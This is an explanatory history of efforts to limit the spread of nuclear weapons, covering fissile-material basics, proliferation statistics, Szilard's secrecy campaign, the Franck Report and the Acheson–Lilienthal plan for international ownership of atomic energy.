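# How the Spread of Nuclear Weapons Was Limited, 1940s to 1970s

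## Background: what spreading nuclear weapons means, and who got them

Nuclear proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons to states that do not have them. The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan that August. The Soviet Union tested its own in 1949 and Britain in 1952, and many officials and scientists expected a lot more states to follow. Over three decades, governments and campaigners tried a series of measures to limit the number: secrecy, a plan to put atomic energy under international ownership, inspections, a ban on most nuclear tests, promises to defend allies, export rules, and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (the NPT), which opened for signature in 1968. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, fewer than the fifteen to twenty-five that President John F. Kennedy warned in 1963 could have them by the 1970s.

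Specialists call the arrival of new nuclear-armed states horizontal proliferation, and the growth or improvement of existing arsenals vertical proliferation. "Proliferation" on its own nearly always means the horizontal kind. The distinction matters because whatever limited the number of nuclear-armed states did much less to limit the number of weapons. Carl Robichaud, who co-leads the nuclear weapons programme at the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy, writes in the magazine Asterisk that the United States and the Soviet Union still had some 57,000 weapons aimed at each other when the Cold War ended.

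### Fissile material, the scarce ingredient

Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. In practice, this is either highly enriched uranium or plutonium separated from used reactor fuel. Neither occurs naturally in usable form, and making them takes large industrial plants. For most governments that have wanted a bomb, those plants have been a bigger obstacle than any secret about the weapon itself.

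The Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme, spent about 21 times as much on the two sites that made the bomb material as on Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed and assembled the bombs. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* breaks down the spending by site to the end of 1945. Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the uranium plants stood, cost $1.19 billion. Hanford in Washington State, where reactors made plutonium, cost $390 million, and Los Alamos cost $74 million. Using the same figures, the historian Alex Wellerstein puts their shares of the total at 63, 21 and 4 percent on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog.

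Some of that money went to trying several methods of enriching uranium, because nobody knew at the outset which would work. The project built three kinds of plant at Oak Ridge, and the two big ones cost around half a billion dollars each. A later state could pick one method and spend less on plants. But it would also spend less on design, because it would already know that a bomb was possible, so the imbalance between the two would remain.

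Knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons spread more easily than the plants that make fissile material for them. Robichaud notes in his Asterisk essay that the know-how did not stay secret for long, and that North Korea, Pakistan and South Africa, all countries of modest means, eventually built weapons. Expertise still matters. An enrichment plant needs good engineers and competent managers, and a programme can stall without either, but this is mostly expertise in making the material.

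Friederike Frieß and colleagues at the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, describe the two industrial routes to fissile material in an appendix to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), an annual survey published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. Only about 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, which can, and enrichment raises that share. The two are forms of the same element and behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a plant has to separate them by their slight difference in mass, and each pass through the machinery separates them only a little. Today's plants mostly use gas centrifuges, which spin uranium in gaseous form at very high speed. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 5 per cent or less, while weapon-grade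 uranium usually exceeds 90 per cent. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 to promote peaceful nuclear technology and inspect its use, treats uranium enriched above 20 per cent as directly usable in weapons. That threshold is a convention, and Frieß and colleagues cite recent studies that put the danger point lower.

The plutonium route begins in a reactor, where neutrons turn some of the uranium-238 in the fuel into plutonium. A reprocessing plant then chemically extracts the plutonium from the used fuel. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* rates this as easier than enrichment, because reprocessing separates different elements using well-established chemistry, while enrichment has to separate two forms of the same element. But used fuel is highly radioactive, so workers have to handle it remotely behind heavy shielding. The state also needs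 a reactor, which is hard to hide. Weapon designers prefer plutonium of a particular composition that ordinary power reactors do not produce, but plutonium from power reactors can also be used in weapons, so a country's civilian stock is still a potential source of weapons material.

### What a civilian programme adds

Electricity companies also have reasons to want enrichment and reprocessing plants. Enrichment makes reactor fuel, and reprocessing recovers plutonium that some reactors can burn. As a result, Frieß and colleagues write, every state that operates a reactor or an enrichment plant has some capability to produce fissile material for weapons.

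A state that makes its own reactor fuel has already done most of the sorting needed to make weapons-grade uranium. Of every thousand atoms of natural uranium, seven are uranium-235. A plant that wasted none of the seven would have to remove 860 atoms of uranium-238 to reach 5 per cent, the reactor grade, but only about 132 more to reach 90 per cent, the weapons grade. A real plant wastes some uranium-235, and the effort does not fall quite as steeply as the number of atoms removed, but the first stage still takes most of the work.

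Japan has gone about as far along the plutonium route as a state without weapons can. At the end of 2024 it owned 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium, with 35.8 tonnes in Britain and France and 8.6 tonnes in Japan under IAEA inspection. Israel has about ninety warheads, according to Kristensen and Korda, and an estimated plutonium stock of less than one tonne.

Enrichment plants have spread to more states without nuclear weapons than reprocessing plants have. Frieß and colleagues list fourteen states with significant enrichment facilities, six of which have no nuclear weapons: Argentina, Brazil, Germany, Iran, Japan and the Netherlands. Argentina shows no sign of actual production, and the condition of Iran's plants has been uncertain since Israel and the United States attacked them in 2025 and 2026. Frieß and colleagues' list of reprocessing states contains only the nine nuclear-armed states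 and Japan. Britain is included although it has shut its plants, and Japan's large plant at Rokkasho has been under construction since 1993 and has yet to open.

Civilian nuclear plants make it easier for a state to build a bomb, but whether it decides to build one is a separate political question. Many people in the 1950s and 1960s saw a reactor as the first step to a bomb. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* identifies two effects that make proliferation less likely. A civilian programme makes outsiders likelier to detect a weapons effort running alongside it and put pressure on the government. It also makes sanctions hurt more, because the country could lose foreign fuel and equipment. Both effects depend on outsiders watching for weapons work and threatening sanctions, and the paper credits them largely to governments that had feared the link between reactors and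 bombs from the start.

### Threshold states, umbrellas and cascades

A threshold state is one that could build nuclear weapons but has not done so. Analysts in the 1950s and 1960s spoke of "Nth countries", and some now use "nuclear latency" to mean the capability rather than the state. Threshold states include Germany, which has an enrichment plant, and Japan, but also states that have the money and the physicists but would need years to build the plants.

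Many of the states most able to build nuclear weapons were allied with a state that already had them. A nuclear umbrella is a nuclear-armed state's promise to defend an ally, if necessary with nuclear weapons. The United States extends one to its partners in NATO, the Western alliance, and to Japan and South Korea. The Soviet Union protected its own allies in the Warsaw Pact and suppressed their nuclear ambitions. Robichaud calls these arrangements transactional, with allies receiving protection in exchange for not having their own nuclear weapons. An umbrella removes much of an ally's reason to build a bomb if the ally believes the promise, but allies have doubted it since the 1950s.

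Nuclear sharing goes further by giving allies a part in controlling or delivering another state's weapons. Kristensen and Korda estimate that 100 to 120 American bombs are now at bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Türkiye and possibly Britain. The bombs remain in American custody, so a country is not counted as nuclear-armed for hosting them.

Policymakers most feared a cascade, in which one state's bomb leads its rivals and neighbours to build their own. The fear had some basis. The Soviet Union followed the United States, India followed China, with which it had fought a war in 1962, and Pakistan followed India. But these responses took four, ten and twenty-four years, measured between first tests, and each of those bombs led to few others. In the cascade policymakers feared, several neighbours would have responded to each new bomb at about the same time.

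### Who acquired the weapons

Ten states have acquired nuclear weapons of their own, and nine still have them. The warhead numbers in the table are Kristensen and Korda's estimates and include retired weapons awaiting dismantling.

| State | First test, or presumed capability | Estimated warheads, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 5,042 |
| Soviet Union (now Russia) | 1949 | 5,420 |
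| Britain | 1952 | 225 |
| France | 1960 | 370 |
| China | 1964 | 620 |
| Israel | No declared test; presumed armed since about 1967 | 90 |
| India | 1974 | 190 |
| South Africa | No declared test; arsenal built in the 1980s, later dismantled | 0 |
| Pakistan | 1998 | 170 |
| North Korea | 2006 | 60 |

The date of a country's first test is a convenient but sometimes misleading marker of when it got nuclear weapons. Israel has never confirmed that it has the bomb. Robichaud's Asterisk essay dates its first weapon to 1967, while Wellerstein, in *Proliferation, Nuclear*, an encyclopedia entry, says only that observers have widely considered it nuclear-armed since the 1960s. India described its 1974 explosion as peaceful. South Africa built and dismantled six weapons without acknowledging any test. Robichaud dates the dismantling to 1989 and Wellerstein to the 1990s, probably because one refers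 to the start of the process and the other to the end.

Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine do not appear in the table, although all three had Soviet weapons on their soil when the Soviet Union broke up. They had not built these weapons, and they gave them up in return for economic and security assistance.

The world has an estimated 12,187 nuclear warheads, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (June 2026). The United States and Russia own almost 86 per cent of them. About 9,745 are in military stockpiles for potential use, and 4,012 of those are on missiles or at bases with operational forces. The total is slightly lower than a year earlier, but only because Russia and the United States are still dismantling retired weapons. Usable stockpiles grew by roughly 130 warheads over the same year, and SIPRI expects the total to start rising too.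 All these numbers are estimates, and the one for Israel is especially rough. The data exchanges under the New START treaty, an official source for the US and Russian figures, ended when the treaty expired in February 2026.

### The puzzle

Far more states could have built a bomb than did. Robichaud counts about two dozen that keep some latent capability as a hedge. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, describes dozens as having the money, science and technology to build one. Robichaud's figure covers deliberate hedging, while the essay's covers ability alone.

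In *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (2017), a state-by-state record, the political scientist Philipp Bleek finds that thirty-one countries at least explored a nuclear weapons programme, sixteen launched one and ten acquired deliverable weapons. (Harvard's Belfer Center, which published the paper, gives seventeen programmes in its summary.) Roughly six in ten of the states that launched a programme therefore got the bomb. More states stopped before that stage, since nearly half of the thirty-one never launched a programme. These numbers suggest that explaining why so few countries got the bomb is mostly a matter of explaining why governments did or did not start a programme. However, the count depends on how broadly "explored" is defined, and it would miss any government that considered a bomb and left no trace.

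Robichaud argues that the vast majority of states weighed the advantages and disadvantages of the bomb and decided against it. That may well be right, but it doesn't explain who or what determined those advantages and disadvantages. It is also possible that many of these governments never much wanted nuclear weapons, and that the forecasters mistook the ability to build them for the intention to do so.

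The claim that anyone prevented a cascade assumes that some states would otherwise have built the bomb, and that a treaty, a threat or an ally's promise stopped them. Neither assumption follows from the fact that only nine states have nuclear weapons. CSIS notes that the NPT's effect is hard to establish because nobody can observe history without the treaty, or a weapons programme that a government was deterred from starting. The failed forecasts of a cascade don't disprove the claim either. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* raises the possibility that the belief in nuclear dominoes failed partly because it frightened governments into the policies that made it false. Separating these explanations requires evidence from particular countries: how far each had got towards a bomb, when it stopped, what outsiders were offering or threatening at the time, and what reasons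 its own officials gave in private.

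## 1939–1949: Scientists warn governments, then the public

Physicists were the first people to try to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, and they began before anyone knew whether such a weapon was possible. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian who had fled Nazi Germany for England, realised in 1933 that a nuclear reaction could sustain itself if each neutron that struck an atom released more than one new neutron. He filed a patent on this chain reaction in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep it secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists working in this dangerous area show their results only to colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries.

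Nobody took this up. The historian Spencer Weart writes in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that Britain's leading physicists thought the reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms Szilard then had in mind. They also suspected that he wanted the patent for the money, and they believed that science could not correct its mistakes without open criticism.

### The failed pact of 1939

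News of fission reached New York, where Szilard now lived, in January 1939. Physicists knew that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus and release energy, but not how many new neutrons each split produced. If each produced more than one, a chain reaction was possible, and perhaps a bomb. Szilard wanted laboratories outside the dictatorships to find the answer and keep it secret.

Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, replied "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down a remote possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that the chain reaction would work and taking precautions.

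In March the Columbia group and a team in Paris under Frédéric Joliot found separately that fission does release neutrons. The French published at once. The Americans sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, then pressed Fermi to have the journal hold the papers back. Fermi still disagreed but accepted that he was outnumbered.

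At the end of March Szilard's circle cabled a proposal to Paris. Authors would still submit papers to journals, to secure credit for their discoveries, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. The British physicists Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft agreed to support the proposal. A rival group in Washington promised to withhold its results, and the editor of the *Physical Review* knew of the plan. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, doubted that it would work but went along with it.

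Joliot refused in the first week of April. Weart, drawing on letters and interviews, finds several reasons. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of science, and he and his colleagues thought a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all. They could hardly believe that every laboratory would keep an unprecedented promise, especially one proposed by two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. If someone broke it, the French would lose the credit, and perhaps the money they needed to develop nuclear power. An American press release had also misled them into thinking that the Washington group had already announced the key result. After the refusal, Columbia told the *Physical Review* to go ahead and print.

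On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). German physicists wrote to the education ministry and the War Office, and in Britain George Thomson decided to warn his government. Katja Grace examined the episode in *Leó Szilárd and the Danger of Nuclear Weapons*, a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from AI. According to the summary in MIRI's *New report* (2015), she concludes that Joliot's decision to publish caused several powers to start weapons programmes. Weart makes the narrower claim that the paper set off official research into nuclear energy in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

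A pact probably could not have held this back for long. Ord (2022) notes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that Fermi, Joliot and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of the chain reaction within about a week of one another once they knew of fission. Any competent physicist could get from the published discovery to the dangerous question of whether a chain reaction was possible, and several laboratories could then have made the measurements to answer it.

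### How American journals came to withhold papers

When war broke out in September 1939, physicists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, but those in neutral America kept publishing. The American government had set up a uranium committee after Szilard and Albert Einstein alerted President Roosevelt, but it did nothing about secrecy. At one of its rare meetings, in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

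Szilard had already begun to hold back his own work. On 14 February Tate (1940), the editor of the *Physical Review*, acknowledged his manuscript on a chain reaction in uranium and carbon, and Szilard asked him to delay printing it. Szilard also used the paper as leverage by showing it to Einstein, who wrote a letter meant for the White House, warning that the paper would appear in print unless someone held it up.

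That spring Szilard persuaded others to hold back papers too. Louis Turner of Princeton had worked out that a reactor should produce the element later named plutonium. He sent Szilard a copy of his paper and agreed to delay publishing it. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish a measurement of how carbon absorbs neutrons, but he withheld it after George Pegram, a senior colleague at Columbia, made the same request.

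Then in June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, who had made neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had just joined a committee of the National Research Council, and he used his position to write to journal editors on his own initiative. The physicist Henry Smyth describes the arrangement in the government's official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, published in August 1945. Editors sent Breit any paper they were unsure of, and he passed it to a small subcommittee, which advised the editor whether to print it. The system had no legal force. It still nominally existed in 1945, but by then few papers came in because so many physicists were doing war work.

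The new arrangement covered only one country and a few journals, and it did not depend on cooperation from Paris. Breit also promised that the withheld papers would appear later with their original dates, so authors would not lose credit. The war probably mattered most. The Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence told Breit that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier, but France was now collapsing.

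### Did the secrecy mislead Germany?

People who think this secrecy had a large effect usually cite the case of graphite. A reactor running on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Graphite, a form of carbon, is a cheap moderator. Heavy water also works, but in 1940 the only plant making much of it was in Norway.

Fermi held back his finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen, in Heidelberg, measured much higher absorption. German physicists gave up on graphite, turned to heavy water and never had enough of it. Weart suggests that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Ord thinks the secrecy probably forced the Germans to rely on heavy water, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged.

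Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, dispute the story of a German blunder. They translated the wartime reports and recalculated the experiments with modern data. Physicists express neutron absorption as a cross section, here in millibarns, and a higher number means more absorption. Bothe measured 9.2 millibarns for the purest graphite that Siemens made in quantity and attributed 7.5 of that to the carbon itself. A German theorist had calculated that a chain reaction needed 7.8 or less, so carbon looked marginal at best.

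Park and colleagues correct the figure for the Siemens graphite to 7.7 and put pure carbon at about 3.2. Most of the difference came from boron, a strong neutron absorber that contaminated the graphite. Bothe missed the boron because he tested the ash of a burned sample, and much of the boron escapes during burning. Fermi ran the same test within two weeks of Bothe and was just as puzzled to find less than half the boron he expected.

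A few months later, Wilhelm Hanle detected the boron in the Siemens graphite, and a German army review in February 1942 acknowledged the impurity. The reviewers rejected graphite anyway, because they thought purer carbon was practically impossible to produce. On the corrected figures, the best graphite in Fermi's first reactor, which started up in December 1942, had a cross-section of 4.1 millibarns. Most of its advantage over the German graphite came from an unusually clean petroleum coke from Pennsylvania, and the rest from hotter furnaces. Germany's imports of American petroleum coke had stopped in January 1940, and the country was short of coke even for making steel.

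If Fermi had published in 1940, the Germans would have seen a value for carbon of 3.0, which their leading theorist, Werner Heisenberg, had already predicted. They might have started looking for boron some months sooner, but they would still have lacked clean coke. On the other hand, a Siemens manager told Heisenberg in 1947 that the firm could have supplied a small quantity of purer graphite in 1940, though the Americans wanted 250 tons for Fermi's reactor. Ord also notes that Soviet physicists published accurate measurements for graphite in a prominent journal and that the Germans appear not to have noticed.

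Turner's plutonium paper is an even weaker example, at least for Germany. According to Ord, the German programme understood by July 1940, only weeks after Turner agreed to wait, that plutonium could be used in a bomb. Grace's overall conclusion, which is consistent with the graphite evidence, is that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project somewhat, but that this may have made little difference because the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

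Secrecy also gave Soviet physicists a clue, and in 1940 they guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb because well-known names had vanished from the journals. The Soviet Union later recruited spies inside the British and American programmes, and Ord reports common estimates that they saved it one to two years. German spies seem to have learned little, but American secrecy did not stop the Soviet Union from becoming the next country to build a bomb.

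### Warnings inside the government, 1944–1945

By 1944 Manhattan Project scientists were less afraid that Germany would get the bomb first. Many began to worry about the post-war world instead (Byers, 2002, *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*). They had no official way to raise the subject. In 1941 Roosevelt had reserved nuclear policy for a few senior officials, and his science adviser Vannevar Bush had told the project's scientists not to discuss it.

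Bohr was famous enough to bypass the officials. He had escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and joined the British team working on the bomb. He argued that the American lead would not last and that countries should agree on controls before anyone used the weapon. He wanted Roosevelt and Churchill to tell Stalin that the project existed and to open talks on controlling the bomb, without handing over the design.

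Bohr's meeting with Churchill in May 1944 went badly. Roosevelt, who met Bohr in August after reading his memorandum, was friendly and seemed to agree with him. But on 19 September Roosevelt and Churchill initialled a note at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park that rejected telling the world about the project. It also called for steps to make sure that Bohr leaked nothing, particularly to the Russians. Ord writes that Bohr convinced Roosevelt and that Churchill then blocked the plan, but this is hard to reconcile with the fact that Roosevelt also initialled the note.

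Ord also argues that, in hindsight, Bohr's plan risked little because Soviet spies were already supplying the secrets. But if Stalin already knew about the bomb, telling him might not have won much trust. Ord leaves open whether the plan would have prevented an arms race, and whether it was a sensible gamble given what Roosevelt and Churchill knew in 1944.

In June 1945 a committee at the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, chaired by the German-born Nobel laureate James Franck, made the case in writing. Its *Report of the Committee on Political and Social Problems* (1945), usually called *The Franck Report*, pointed out that scientists in other countries knew the basic facts, so the United States could not keep the bomb to itself for more than a few years. The committee warned that without international control, an arms race would begin as soon as the Americans revealed the weapon.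 It estimated that other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight or ten to draw level.

Franck's committee therefore opposed a surprise attack on Japan, which it believed would destroy the trust that an agreement needed. It suggested showing the bomb to representatives of other nations in a desert or on a barren island. For control, it suggested that governments could either ration uranium ore or let countries mine freely and account for every pound. In the closing passage of its report, quoted by Vaynman (2005), the committee asked the government to treat the decision as one of "long-range national policy rather than military expediency".

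The report went to the Secretary of War, and there is no sign that it changed the decision. At about the same time, a panel of Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Arthur Compton considered a harmless demonstration and reluctantly concluded that none was likely to make Japan surrender.

The forecast was good, though. The first Soviet test came about four years later, whereas General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had thought it might take twenty. But the Soviet Union was the easiest country to predict, because it was a great power with excellent physicists, spies at Los Alamos and a rival that had the bomb. An accurate forecast for the Soviet Union did not mean that forecasts for the dozens of smaller countries that worried officials later would also be accurate.

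Meanwhile, Szilard had gone to see James Byrnes, soon to be President Truman's Secretary of State. By Szilard's account, Byrnes said that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars. On 17 July Szilard and sixty-nine colleagues signed a petition to Truman. They asked him not to use the bomb unless Japan had been told the full surrender terms and had refused them, and to consider that using it might start an arms race. The petition went through the project's chain of command, where Groves held it until the start of August, and it never reached Truman.

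### The public campaign and the fight over control

After Hiroshima the scientists could speak in public, but only within limits that, Ord explains, Groves had commissioned the Smyth Report to set. They could discuss anything in the report, and anyone who revealed more risked prosecution. It described how to separate isotopes, build reactors and make plutonium, but not implosion, the method of detonating a plutonium bomb. The editors cut a sentence about reactor poisoning from the second edition. Poisoning is a build-up of by-products that can shut down a reactor. Soviet readers compared the two editions line by line and realised from the deletion that the problem was important.

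Scientists formed associations at Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, and in November 1945 these joined to create the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which soon became the Federation of American Scientists. Its founders held that there was "no secret to be kept", as Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* (2012) recounts. They thought Soviet scientists were as capable as American ones and that withholding information would delay them only slightly. Nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania tried to show how little secrecy protected. They held a seminar that started from the Smyth Report, worked out what it had left out, and wrote up the results as a book, but the War Department objected.

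According to the Federation of American Scientists, the most pressing question was who would control atomic energy in the United States. The May–Johnson bill, drafted in the War Department and introduced in October 1945, would have created a part-time commission on which officers could serve. It would also have set heavy penalties for disclosing information. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence supported the bill at first, but many younger scientists went to Washington to lobby against it. They feared military control of research and thought that a programme run by generals would make American offers of international control look insincere.

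The War Department's bill stalled. In December, Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut, who chaired a new Senate committee on atomic energy, introduced a rival bill that put a full-time civilian commission in charge. Truman backed it and signed the resulting Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. This was the movement's clearest success, since Congress might well have passed the War Department's bill quickly without the protests.

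But the act was much stricter on secrecy than the scientists had wanted. Congress tightened the bill after news broke in February 1946 of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. The act made nearly all information about weapons and fissile material secret by default, with penalties up to death for the worst breaches. It also ended most nuclear cooperation with other countries, including Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb. In January 1947 British ministers decided to build their own bomb. They would probably have done so anyway, since many of them thought a great power needed one, but the act meant they could not rely on a shared programme.

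Scientists also went beyond lobbying and appealed to the public. *One World or None*, a collection of essays published in March 1946, included contributions from Bohr, Einstein, Oppenheimer and Szilard. In it, the physicist Philip Morrison, who had inspected the damage at Hiroshima, described what the same kind of bomb would do to New York. The book sold about 100,000 copies. That spring Einstein became chairman of the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, which raised money for public education.

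Eugene Rabinowitch, who had written much of the Franck Report, co-founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in Chicago in December 1945. In June 1947 a clock appeared on the magazine's cover, set at seven minutes to midnight to represent how close the world was to catastrophe.

### What the campaign changed

Polls in autumn 1945 found that large majorities of Americans wanted to keep the secret of the bomb, a policy the scientists called futile. Leonard Cottrell and Sylvia Eberhart studied public opinion more closely in *American Opinion on World Affairs in the Atomic Age* (1948). Interviewers questioned national samples in June and August 1946, before and after the American bomb tests at Bikini Atoll, using a large poll and a smaller set of long, open-ended interviews. Nearly everyone had heard of the bomb, but few people described it as a serious worry in their own lives. Many said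 they could do nothing about it and preferred to leave it to the authorities.

These surveys cannot isolate the effect of the scientists' campaign, because both rounds took place after it had begun. They do suggest a flaw in the campaigners' assumption that people who understood the danger would demand international control, since by mid-1946 many people knew of the danger without demanding anything.

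In *By the Bomb's Early Light* (1985), a history of how Americans responded to the bomb up to 1950, Paul Boyer argues that the scientists' reliance on fear backfired. When hopes for international control collapsed, frightened people turned to American nuclear superiority for protection. Officials and the press also promoted civil defence and the peaceful uses of atomic energy, which made the bomb seem more manageable. As the Cold War set in, calling for an agreement with Moscow became risky. In 1948 a congressional committee publicly attacked Edward Condon, one of the movement's leading lobbyists, as a security risk.

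Boyer's explanation is plausible but hard to test, since the Soviet takeover in Czechoslovakia and the Berlin blockade would have pushed opinion the same way without any campaign. In 1946 the United States proposed international ownership of atomic energy, in a plan Oppenheimer helped write, but the Soviet Union rejected it. After that, the movement had no practical proposal to rally people behind.

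Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied the years 1944 to 1951. In an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (2023), they write that public opinion can push governments towards cooperation but is easily manipulated and poorly informed. They add that technical experts need political skill to have much influence. Ord judges the scientists more harshly. He credits them with real foresight and some successes, but does not think their efforts clearly did good overall. He also notes that spies leaked their technical work, which sped up the Soviet bomb.

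The Emergency Committee had largely stopped work by 1949. When the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb that August, the *Bulletin* moved its clock to three minutes to midnight. In January 1950 Truman announced that the United States would develop the hydrogen bomb. Twelve physicists publicly asked the government to promise never to use it first, but Truman did not. Large-scale protest did not return until 1954, when fallout from a hydrogen bomb test gave people a more immediate reason to worry.

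## 1945–1949: The plan to put atomic energy under international ownership

The scientists who lobbied for international control in 1945 had no detailed plan, but governments soon adopted the principle. On 15 November 1945 President Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada declared that no single nation could keep a monopoly of the bomb, and they called for a United Nations commission to propose controls. The Soviet Union agreed to the commission in Moscow in December, and the General Assembly created it in January 1946.

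The US government now needed a proposal. Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, with Vannevar Bush and General Groves among its members. The committee gave the work to five consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency, chaired the group. Oppenheimer was its physicist, and the other three were executives from Monsanto, General Electric and New Jersey Bell. They worked on almost nothing else for more than seven weeks. They had expected only to list the options, but they unanimously recommended one plan. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) set it out in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.

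### Why inspection would not be enough

The common proposal at the time was for nations to promise not to make atomic bombs and for international inspectors to check that they kept the promise. The consultants began with this idea and rejected it. Atomic power and atomic bombs depend on much the same plants, so a government could lawfully mine uranium, enrich it and run reactors, and differ only in its intentions from a government preparing for war. Inspectors would have to work out what those intentions were.

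Inspection would also be an enormous job. A single gaseous diffusion plant, a type of enrichment plant used at Oak Ridge, would need about 300 inspectors. They would have to read the instruments, question employees of every rank, and keep track of where a country's scientists worked. The consultants expected Americans to find this as obnoxious as anyone else would. They also doubted that good scientists would take a job auditing and looking for signs of bad faith. Without good scientists, the inspectors would fall behind the people they were inspecting and could hardly search for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

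The consultants' main objection to relying on inspection was political. If every country could run the dangerous plants, each would suspect its rivals of cheating, and that suspicion would be a reason to start a secret programme of its own. Even skilled inspectors could not remove that motive. Governments were already competing for uranium ore, and the consultants thought this rivalry could become far more intense than the one over oil.

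### Dangerous work and safe work

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report (1946) proposed that only an international body be allowed to mine uranium, enrich it, or run reactors that made plutonium. Anyone else who did these things would be breaking the law, whatever their purpose. It is much easier to spot a prohibited operation than to find out whether a permitted one is being misused.

The plan could work only if the list of things to watch was short, and the consultants argued that it was. Uranium is the only material found in nature in any quantity that can sustain a chain reaction, and rich deposits occur only under special geological conditions. The consultants added thorium to the list as a precaution, because a state that already had some uranium could use thorium to make more bomb material.

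The Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946 called an activity dangerous if it solved one of the main problems of making a bomb, or could do so after minor alterations. Those problems were obtaining the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235, and turning it into a weapon. An international body would therefore have taken over mining, enrichment, plutonium production and research on atomic explosives. Nations and private firms could have kept the rest, including radioactive tracers for medicine and small research reactors.

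The consultants were willing to leave some large power reactors in national hands if they ran on "denatured" fuel, meaning fissile material mixed with a substance that made it unusable in a bomb until a chemical or enrichment plant removed the substance. They estimated that a state diverting the fuel from one such reactor would need two or three years to make a small number of weapons.

Denaturing was the weakest part of the scheme. It raised so many questions after publication that Groves convened a group of Manhattan Project scientists to review it, according to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), a State Department press statement. Diluting uranium-235 with enough uranium-238 does make it useless for a bomb unless a state enriches it again, but nobody has found an equivalent for plutonium, the fuel the consultants most expected to supply. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) are therefore a little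 too sweeping when they write in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the plan and its lessons, that denaturing is not technically possible. The consultants had at least warned that the line between safe and dangerous would move, and they wanted the international body to keep redrawing it.

### The Atomic Development Authority

The consultants called this body the Atomic Development Authority. It would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium deposits, run the mines and refineries, and take over plants like those at Oak Ridge and Hanford. It would lease denatured fuel to governments and license their reactors. It would also do research on atomic explosives, so that its staff could recognise a new route to the bomb.

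Inspection would be a by-product of this work. An engineer who visited a national reactor to give advice would learn more than an auditor could, and the chance to do research would attract better people than police work would. The consultants suggested that if the Authority suspected a hidden plant in a place it had no right to enter, it might take its evidence to the International Court, which could ask the government concerned to let inspectors in.

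The consultants also had to consider what would happen if a government seized the Authority's plants on its territory. Because United Nations guards could be no more than a token force, they proposed spreading the plants and stockpiles among countries, so that no nation had many more than its rivals. A seizure would then be a clear warning of war, and the other powers could respond by seizing similar plants within their own borders. The Authority would also keep its stocks small and, where possible, in forms unsuitable for bombs.

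The plan had a serious drawback, because the Authority would have put plants that make fissile material in countries that had none. Bernard Baruch, who later presented the American proposal, said that another country might need several years to build a bomb from scratch. Once the Authority's plants were running, a government that seized one might need only twelve months, or much less if it had prepared in secret. The consultants were therefore willing to shorten the time host countries would need to build a bomb, in return for removing much of the reason to want one and making the first step toward one visible to everyone. This exchange was worthwhile only if other governments acted on the warning, and the consultants did not say how they could be made to.

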